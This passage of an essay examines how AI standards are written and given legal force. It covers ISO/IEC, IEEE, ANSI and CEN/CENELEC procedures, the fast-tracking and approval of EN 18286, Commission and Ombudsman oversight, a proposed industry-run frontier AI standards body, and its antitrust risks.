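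ISO and IEC moved to a single aligned edition of their Directives in 2026, as ISO/IEC JTC 1's *Newsletter No.10 (Q2 2026)* (2026) notes. Under earlier editions, only national bodies could appeal. An appeal against a decision of SC 42, the AI subcommittee, would go first to JTC 1, then to the ISO and IEC management boards, and finally to their governing councils. The grounds were wider than ANSI's. A national body could argue that a decision broke the rules, or that it was bad for international trade, safety, health or the environment. But an appeal about a draft had to raise a question of principle or a threat to the reputation of ISO or IEC.

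The patients' group would therefore have to persuade ANSI, the American national body, to appeal on its behalf. Even appeals by national bodies can fail. In 2008 the national bodies of Brazil, India, South Africa and Venezuela appealed against the fast-track approval in JTC 1 of Office Open XML, Microsoft's document format, but the management boards declined to take the appeals further.

IEEE's rules are closer to ANSI's. Its standards board has long required that 75% of a ballot group return ballots, that fewer than 30% abstain, and that 75% of the yes and no votes be in favour. IEEE sends unresolved negative comments back to the voters along with the replies. People directly and materially affected by a standard can appeal on procedural grounds, first to the responsible committee and then to the standards board.

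| Rules | Approvals needed if 20 of 30 return ballots and 4 abstain | Who can appeal | Who cannot |
|---|---|---|---|
| ANSI's example | 11 | Parties with a direct and material interest who can show harm | Those who cannot show harm; those with a purely technical complaint, unless the developer allows it |
| NIST canvass | 14 | As for ANSI | As for ANSI |
| ISO/IEC | 12, if all the voters are participating members | National bodies | Companies, charities and individual experts |
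| IEEE | None: the ballot fails because 23 must return it | Directly and materially affected people, on procedure | Those without such an interest; those with a purely technical complaint |

### The vote that CEN and CENELEC offered to skip

All these steps take time, and by autumn 2025 Europe's AI standards were badly late. The AI Act's duties for high-risk systems were then due to apply from August 2026. National members normally vote on a European draft twice, first in the public enquiry, which invites comments, and then in the Formal Vote, which decides on the final text.

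ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) describes two exceptional measures that the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC adopted in mid-October 2025. The boards allowed CEN and CENELEC to publish an AI standard without a Formal Vote if its enquiry vote was positive. They also asked JTC 21, the European AI committee, to have small groups of already active experts finish six of the most delayed drafts. Two weeks earlier, the boards had postponed new projects with no direct link to the European Commission's request.

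The leaders of several AI standards projects asked CEN and CENELEC to restore the normal consensus process, according to MLex's *Leading EU AI standard-setters ask to reinstate consensus-driven process* (2025). They objected that having handpicked experts finish the drafts would violate the organisations' own rules and the core principles of standardisation. Their opposition carries some weight because they had the most to gain from finishing quickly, though they also stood to lose control of their drafts.

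CEN and CENELEC replied that the measures were exceptional and temporary. In their *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), they promised to send each draft to its working group "for information and final comments" and then to a public enquiry open to all national members and stakeholders. The chair of JTC 21 also prepared an implementation plan to address the experts' concerns. The law firm CMS notes in *Speed vs Safety* (2025) that the organisations were relying on existing rules to shorten the procedure.

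This is a fair answer to the complaint about drafting groups, provided that the working groups could still change the text. It does much less for objectors. If CEN and CENELEC skipped the Formal Vote, they would deal with comments from the enquiry in the next version. Even if an objection was correct, they could publish the faulty text and leave it in use until the revision was ready. Companies might meanwhile gain a presumption of conformity by following it.

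ANSI would not accept this for an ordinary American National Standard, but it also allows a faster process in certain circumstances. A developer can issue a provisional standard after a ballot as short as two weeks if two thirds of those voting approve. The developer must circulate voters' comments but need not try to resolve them. No one has a guaranteed right to appeal, though an affected party can request that the standard be withdrawn for cause.

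In return, the cover must identify the standard as provisional, the developer must start the ordinary process within 45 days, and the provisional text expires after two years at most. Under the October 2025 measures, JTC 21 was to begin work on the next version immediately after publication, but the first version would not expire even if that work took years.

### What happened to EN 18286

EN 18286 sets out how a provider of AI systems should run its quality management, the internal system for making sure that its products meet the AI Act's requirements. It was the first standard to test the new measures. Smith's *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence* dates the Commission's request to May 2023 and the project's approval to October 2024. The working group agreed on the draft unanimously on 14 October 2025, the day the boards began the meeting that adopted the shortcut. The public enquiry opened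 on 30 October, according to iTeh Standards' catalogue entry, *prEN 18286*.

The draft failed the enquiry that closed in January 2026, missing both required thresholds, one for the number of national members in favour and the other for the population they represent. The enquiry also produced 1,288 comments, according to ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026). The experts who wrote the text were unanimous, but Europe's national members were not ready to accept it, which is a good argument for consulting people outside the drafting group.

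The project editor prepared a response to each comment, and the committee scheduled a five-day meeting in London in early March for people who wanted a response reconsidered. Five eight-hour days would allow less than two minutes per comment, so the schedule depended on most commenters accepting the editor's proposed responses.

Some people may have commented too late for that meeting. DIN (2026), the German national body, published the German and English draft on 20 February and invited comments until 20 April. By then the European enquiry had been closed for almost three months. Late German comments could still have influenced DIN's next vote, but they were much less likely to change the text.

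The failed enquiry also ruled out the shortcut, which required a positive result. EN 18286 appears to have gone through a Formal Vote. The catalogue entry in iTeh Standards' *Artificial intelligence* (2026) shows that a vote on formal approval closed on 11 June 2026, and CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026) also dates the approval to June. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC adopted standard on quality management system for EU AI Act* (2026) gives the adoption date as 12 July, possibly because it tracks a later administrative step. None of the three gives the vote count, so it is unclear how many of the countries that rejected the draft in January changed their votes.

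CEN and CENELEC announced the standard's publication on 30 July, in *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026). Following the standard gave no presumption of conformity until the EU's Official Journal published a reference to it. The Commission announced that reference on 19 October, according to the Spanish engineering portal Ingenieros.es, in *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026).

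EN 18286 therefore appears to have followed the full route despite the exceptional measures. A little under a year passed between the start of the enquiry and the reported citation. The more controversial drafts are a better test of the shortcut. According to CMS, the fast-tracked subjects are trustworthiness, datasets and bias. In February 2026 the working group on datasets and bias was still revising both drafts and hoped to send them to the Commission by mid-June, before any public enquiry.

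### Speed in the Commission's 2026 proposal

The Standardisation Regulation that the Commission proposed in October 2026 would make some ways of speeding up standardisation permanent. It would set firmer deadlines and clarify when the Commission can fall back on common specifications, technical rules that it adopts itself. It would also let companies use "interim deliverables" to support conformity while committees are still working on the full standard, according to EUbusiness.

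Other parts of the proposal would help objectors by creating repositories with free access to standards developed under EU law and by adding transparency and accountability requirements. Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho separately asked the Commission in November to secure more openness from the bodies that write AI standards, according to the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

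Like the October 2025 shortcut, interim deliverables could let companies rely on a text before anyone had answered the objections to it. They could also reduce the pressure to finish the full standard. Parliament and the Council could limit both problems by copying ANSI's rules for provisional standards, especially the two-year expiry date.

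## Whether fair procedure is enough when regulation relies on the standard

A committee could follow every rule on participation and objections and still produce a standard that no regulator should rely on. The case for using private standards in regulation therefore needs more than fair procedure. A private standard may guide regulation if:

1. the people it affects can take part fairly;
2. the committee answers their objections;
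3. the questions it settles are ones that experts and interested parties may settle;
4. a public authority decides whether it gains legal force.

AI committees have a mixed record on participation and objections. Even if one did well on both, it might not be the right body to settle the question, and its answer might not deserve legal force. ANSI's requirements contain very little on either point.

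### Technical questions and questions of rights

The best-known objection comes from the technology law scholars Michael Veale and Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius. In *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021), they argued that the draft left so much to standards that the real rule-making would happen in CEN and CENELEC, which had little experience of fundamental rights. Companies could interpret the law themselves, but most would follow a standard because it would be cheaper and safer. The European Parliament would not be able to veto the standards.

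European Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho later raised a similar concern in a September 2025 letter to the Commission's president, *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*. She warned that CEN and CENELEC would have to make not only technical choices but also "broader discretionary choices" about how companies should design and use high-risk AI systems to protect people's safety and rights.

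A hypothetical example of hiring software shows the problem. One hundred people from each of two groups apply for jobs, and the software selects 80% of the qualified applicants and 20% of the unqualified ones in each group.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 100 | 100 |
| Qualified applicants | 50 | 20 |
| Qualified applicants selected | 40 | 16 |
| Unqualified applicants selected | 10 | 16 |
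| Total selected | 50 | 32 |
| Qualified share of those selected | 80% | 50% |

The software makes errors at the same rate for both groups, so it is fair by one common measure. But group B's selection rate is only 64% of group A's, well below the American four-fifths rule of thumb. To meet that rule, the developer would have to accept either different error rates or a less accurate system. A statistician can prove that the two measures conflict, but the choice between them depends on what employers owe applicants.

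The usual reply is that legislators set the aims and standards supply only the means. EU product law has worked this way since 1985, with essential requirements in legislation and technical detail in standards. The AI Act, for example, requires companies to look for bias in their data, and a standard can explain how. And discrimination law still applies to an employer whose software follows the standard.

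This reply works well for questions such as what a system should log or how to document a test. It is much weaker when the legal aim is vague. The Act requires high-risk systems to have an "appropriate" level of accuracy, and a committee that turns this into a number decides how many mistakes the public must accept. If the committee instead lets each company choose and document its own level, the party with the most to gain from a lenient level makes that decision.

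It would be better for committees to define how to measure accuracy or bias and for a public authority to set the acceptable level. Officials could not set a level for every product, and they would often be slower than a committee. But they could start with the few uses in which an error can deprive someone of a job, a loan or a place at university.

### What the Commission checks

In Europe, the Commission decides which standards gain legal force by choosing which ones to cite in the Official Journal. While JTC 21 drafts standards, CEN and CENELEC must report progress every six months, and seven Commission officials take part in the committee as non-voting observers. After citation, the European Parliament or a member state can formally object, and the Commission then decides whether to keep, restrict or withdraw the reference.

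In its February 2026 reply to the Ombudsman, the European Commission describes a checklist for assessing standards. A standard should be consistent with EU legislation and clear enough to leave no room for arbitrary choices. Its tests should be reproducible, and it should not interpret legal requirements. In February 2025, about a dozen officials tried the checklist on all the AI drafts. They found problems with the drafts' level of technical detail, structure and scope, and with how the drafts fitted together.

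The Commission has also rejected a prominent international standard, ISO/IEC 42001, concluding that it could not satisfy Article 17 of the AI Act, which requires a quality management system. The standard and the Act had different overall objectives and concepts of risk. The Act defines risk by the probability and severity of harm, while ISO's management standards usually define it as the effect of uncertainty, which can include uncertainty about a company's own goals. A fairer ballot would not have fixed this mismatch, so the case is good evidence that official review adds something fair procedure cannot.

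But the Commission also says it cannot interfere with technical content if a standard meets the law's aims. If officials treat the choice between two measures of fairness as technical content, no public authority will review it. The checklist does not solve this problem, because a committee must either interpret the Act by putting a number on "appropriate" accuracy or leave room for arbitrary choices by omitting the number.

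The reviewers' independence is another concern. Five of the seven observers work in the AI Office unit that supervises the AI Act's implementation, and the Commission is relying on that unit's expertise to assess the finished standards. Officials may find it hard to reject a text they spent two years helping the committee improve. But they can raise problems early. When the Commission relied on outside consultants for these assessments, it often discovered faults only after the committee had finished.

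The Commission can write its own common specifications if a standard proves inadequate. In February 2026 it had no plans to do so for AI, though it said it would reconsider if a finished standard failed its assessment. Having no alternative ready makes it harder for the Commission to reject a standard, because companies might have nothing to follow until a replacement was written.

### Public access to standards with legal effect

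Two rulings by the EU Court of Justice explain why the Commission cannot treat harmonised standards as purely private documents. *James Elliott Construction* (2016) arose from an Irish dispute over stone that had damaged a building. The Court held that it could interpret the harmonised standard for the stone because the standard formed part of EU law. The Court also relied on the Commission's duty to monitor the drafting closely.

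The 2024 ruling, C-588/21 P, arose after two non-profits, Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know, asked the Commission for copies of four harmonised standards, mostly on toy safety. The Commission refused in order to protect the standards bodies' commercial interests, and the EU's General Court upheld the refusal. The Court of Justice overturned both decisions. It reasoned that people must be able to read the law that applies to them, so there was an overriding public interest in disclosure. It did not decide whether copyright protects harmonised standards.

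The Commission accepts that it must disclose harmonised standards that are part of EU law, but says they become part of it only once it has cited them. On this reasoning, EN 18286, the quality management standard, has been part of EU law since the Commission cited it in October 2026, and anyone can ask the Commission for a copy.

Getting an answer can take a long time, though. A European Commission decision (2025) concerns a list of standards that a lawyer's clients first requested on 31 May 2024. In November they had to ask the Commission to reconsider, and it answered in 2025, at least seven months after the first request. A small company that needed the text to design a product could hardly wait that long.

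The ruling also does little to help the public while a committee is still drafting. The Commission argues that drafts, agendas and minutes are not EU law, so the Court's reasoning does not cover them. It adds that it must withhold them because disclosure would harm CEN and CENELEC commercially. CEN and CENELEC's code of conduct also forbids participants to reveal who said what, or who the speakers work for, without consent.

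The European Ombudsman was not convinced that the ruling settled the matter. In an April letter, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* (2026), she noted that the Court had taken no position on agendas, minutes or lists of participants. The Commission's commercial argument is plausible for drafts, which national standards bodies often sell, but much weaker for a list of experts' employers.

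### What the Ombudsman found

The inquiry began with a complaint from Corporate Europe Observatory in July 2025. The group wanted the Commission to publish experts' affiliations, require consultants to name their clients, make minutes and working documents public, and improve the balance of interests. It proposed rules like those for the Commission's own expert groups.

The Ombudsman opened the inquiry that September. She found it difficult to reconcile the case law with the Commission's earlier statement that it "is not responsible" for what the standards bodies produce or how they produce it. In its reply, the Commission accepted a duty to monitor the process in detail and to check the finished standards, but maintained that the technical content was a matter for the standards bodies.

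The European Ombudsman decided the case on 25 November 2026 and found no maladministration. According to the official summary, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable, the standards underwent "meaningful substantive review" before the Commission approved them, and the Commission was working to increase civil society's participation.

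The European Ombudsman nevertheless stressed the importance of transparency for measures that play a key role in implementing EU law. She asked the Commission to use the means it has to encourage the standards bodies to be more open, and suggested ways to do so. Her office announced this two days later as a request for more transparency. The request does not bind the Commission, and it is much milder than the disclosure rules the complainant wanted.

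The decision supports the claim that a public authority controls which AI standards gain legal force in Europe. But the Commission had cited its first AI standard only five weeks earlier, so the Ombudsman had little of the Commission's practice to judge. Her finding also concerns the Commission's conduct, so it does not clear JTC 21 of the charge that industry dominates it.

### A standards body without public oversight

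In the United States, the largest AI companies are planning a body with much less public control. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic tentatively call it the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, according to *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026), which summarises a report in The Information. The body would reportedly set standards for testing models before release, reporting safety incidents and certifying outside auditors. In late September the planners were considering candidates for chief executive, and they hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027.

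The idea came from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who in July called for an American organisation to test the most powerful models before release. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reports his argument that industry should provide most of the funding, because the organisation would need enough money to attract "world-class technical talent" and pay for the computing power that large-scale tests require. The argument is serious because testers who understand the models less well than their developers will miss things.

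ANSI's requirements would not automatically bind the Authority, but they are a useful test of the plan.

| Requirement | What the Authority would have to do | Likely difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Openness | Let rivals, customers and researchers vote without joining | Some tests may involve secret or dangerous information |
| Lack of dominance | Give fair consideration to views the founders dislike | The founders may supply most of the money and expertise |
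| Balance | Seek voters other than AI developers | All three founders are producers |
| Coordination and harmonisation | Try to resolve conflicts with American National Standards | The duty does not cover European or ISO/IEC standards |
| Notification | Announce projects in time for others to join | Companies may want to release models before a comment period ends |
| Consideration of views and objections | Answer written comments, including the public's | Critics may have no access to the models |
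| Consensus vote | Record a vote of the consensus body | If only the founders vote, any two of them make a two-thirds majority |
| Appeals | Hear complaints impartially | Auditors may depend on the founders for work |
| Written procedures | Give its rules to any interested party | Its enforcement powers were still unclear in September |
| ANSI's policies | Avoid requiring a particular certifier | It may want to certify auditors itself |

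Balance would be the easiest of these to fix. If each founder had one vote, the Authority would need at least six voters from other interest categories to meet ANSI's usual limit of one third per category for safety standards. Certification would be harder, because a standard that required an audit by an Authority-certified auditor would probably break ANSI's rule against requiring a particular certifier. The Authority might have to let other bodies certify auditors too.

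Dominance would be the hardest problem. The founders could hold a third of the votes and still control the Authority if it depended on them for money, computing power and access to models. Fixed contributions over several years would help, because no company could then withdraw its money after a bad test result.

### What the plan leaves out of its model

The companies based the plan on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that writes and enforces rules for American brokerage firms. But FINRA works under close public supervision. It must file proposed rule changes with the federal Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which publishes them for comment and must approve most of them before they take effect. A firm that FINRA disciplines can appeal to the SEC and then to a federal court. FINRA's by-laws also require more public members than industry members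 on its board.

American courts take this supervision seriously. In *Alpine Securities v. FINRA* (2024), a federal appeals court held that FINRA probably could not expel a firm before the SEC could review the decision. The court reasoned that the Constitution does not let a private body exercise government power without government control.

According to Stan, the AI companies first wanted federal oversight too, but a draft White House executive order failed to win enough support within the Trump administration. Their present plan therefore keeps FINRA's industry expertise but leaves out the public agency that makes FINRA's rules acceptable. ANSI accreditation would improve the Authority's procedures, but it would not replace that agency, because ANSI is also a private organisation and has no power to decide what the law should require.

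Public oversight matters even while the Authority's standards are voluntary, because they could gain legal effect without any official approving them. The Texas defence covers any nationally recognised framework. The three best-known American AI developers could probably claim that recognition quickly for a framework they wrote, and they would then have set the terms of their own legal defence.

### The charge of a cartel

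Aidan Gomez, the chief executive of the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the dominant American laboratories in September of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He did not object to rules for AI. "The dispute is over who writes them," he wrote, and over who may take part and whose interests the rules protect. Cohere competes with all three founders, so it also has an interest, but the requirements on openness and balance exist to prevent what it is complaining about.

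The antitrust scholar Herbert Hovenkamp distinguishes genuine standard-setting from agreements to restrain innovation. *Restraints on Innovation* (2007) argues that such restraints can do far more economic harm than restraints on prices. A shared test of whether a model helps people build weapons looks like genuine standard-setting, since each company can find its own way to pass. If AI companies instead promised each other not to train a more capable model before an agreed date, they would be restraining innovation, even if they called the agreement a standard.

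In 1969 the US Justice Department accused the largest American car makers of using a joint research programme to delay pollution controls. The companies, which settled without a trial, had presented their cooperation as a way to solve a public problem faster, much as AI companies might.

The line matters because leaders of the same companies have called for a slowdown. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for one on 12 September, with support from Hassabis and OpenAI's Sam Altman. Three days later OpenAI confirmed that the companies were working on a standards body. Safety is a weak legal defence for a private agreement to limit competition, even though a slowdown may be a good idea. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court rejected the argument that competition between engineers was itself too dangerous to allow. Companies that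 want a collective slowdown would be in a much stronger legal position if they asked legislators to require it.

Some cases will fall between the two. A very expensive safety test might be justified by the danger and still shut out small developers. Giving those developers a vote would not settle whether the test was worth the cost, but it would make the founders defend the expense.

Fair procedure also brings some legal protection. Under the Standards Development Organization Advancement Act of 2004, American courts must weigh the benefits of a qualifying body's standards work against any harm to competition. To qualify, a body needs the five attributes listed in Circular A-119. If it also notifies the authorities in time, it is liable for actual damages instead of triple damages. The Act does not protect the companies that take part, so the founders of even a well-run Authority could still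 face a cartel claim.

### MLCommons and the route through ISO

MLCommons shows that an industry consortium can give up control of its standards. Its AILuminate benchmark, first released in December 2024, measures how often a chatbot gives unsafe responses in twelve hazard categories. The consortium is taking its benchmark work into ISO, where only national bodies vote. Its members can still argue for their methods but cannot approve an international standard by themselves.

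This route is likely to be slower than publishing a benchmark directly, and it gives no guarantee of balance between industry and everyone else.

A benchmark is a better subject for a private committee than a rule about which models a company may release, but it still involves value judgements, because someone has to decide which responses count as unsafe. AILuminate's grades are also largely comparative, so "Good" means roughly as many unsafe responses as a reference system gives. This helps a buyer choose between chatbots. A regulator could use the same test, but would have to decide for itself how many unsafe responses are too many.
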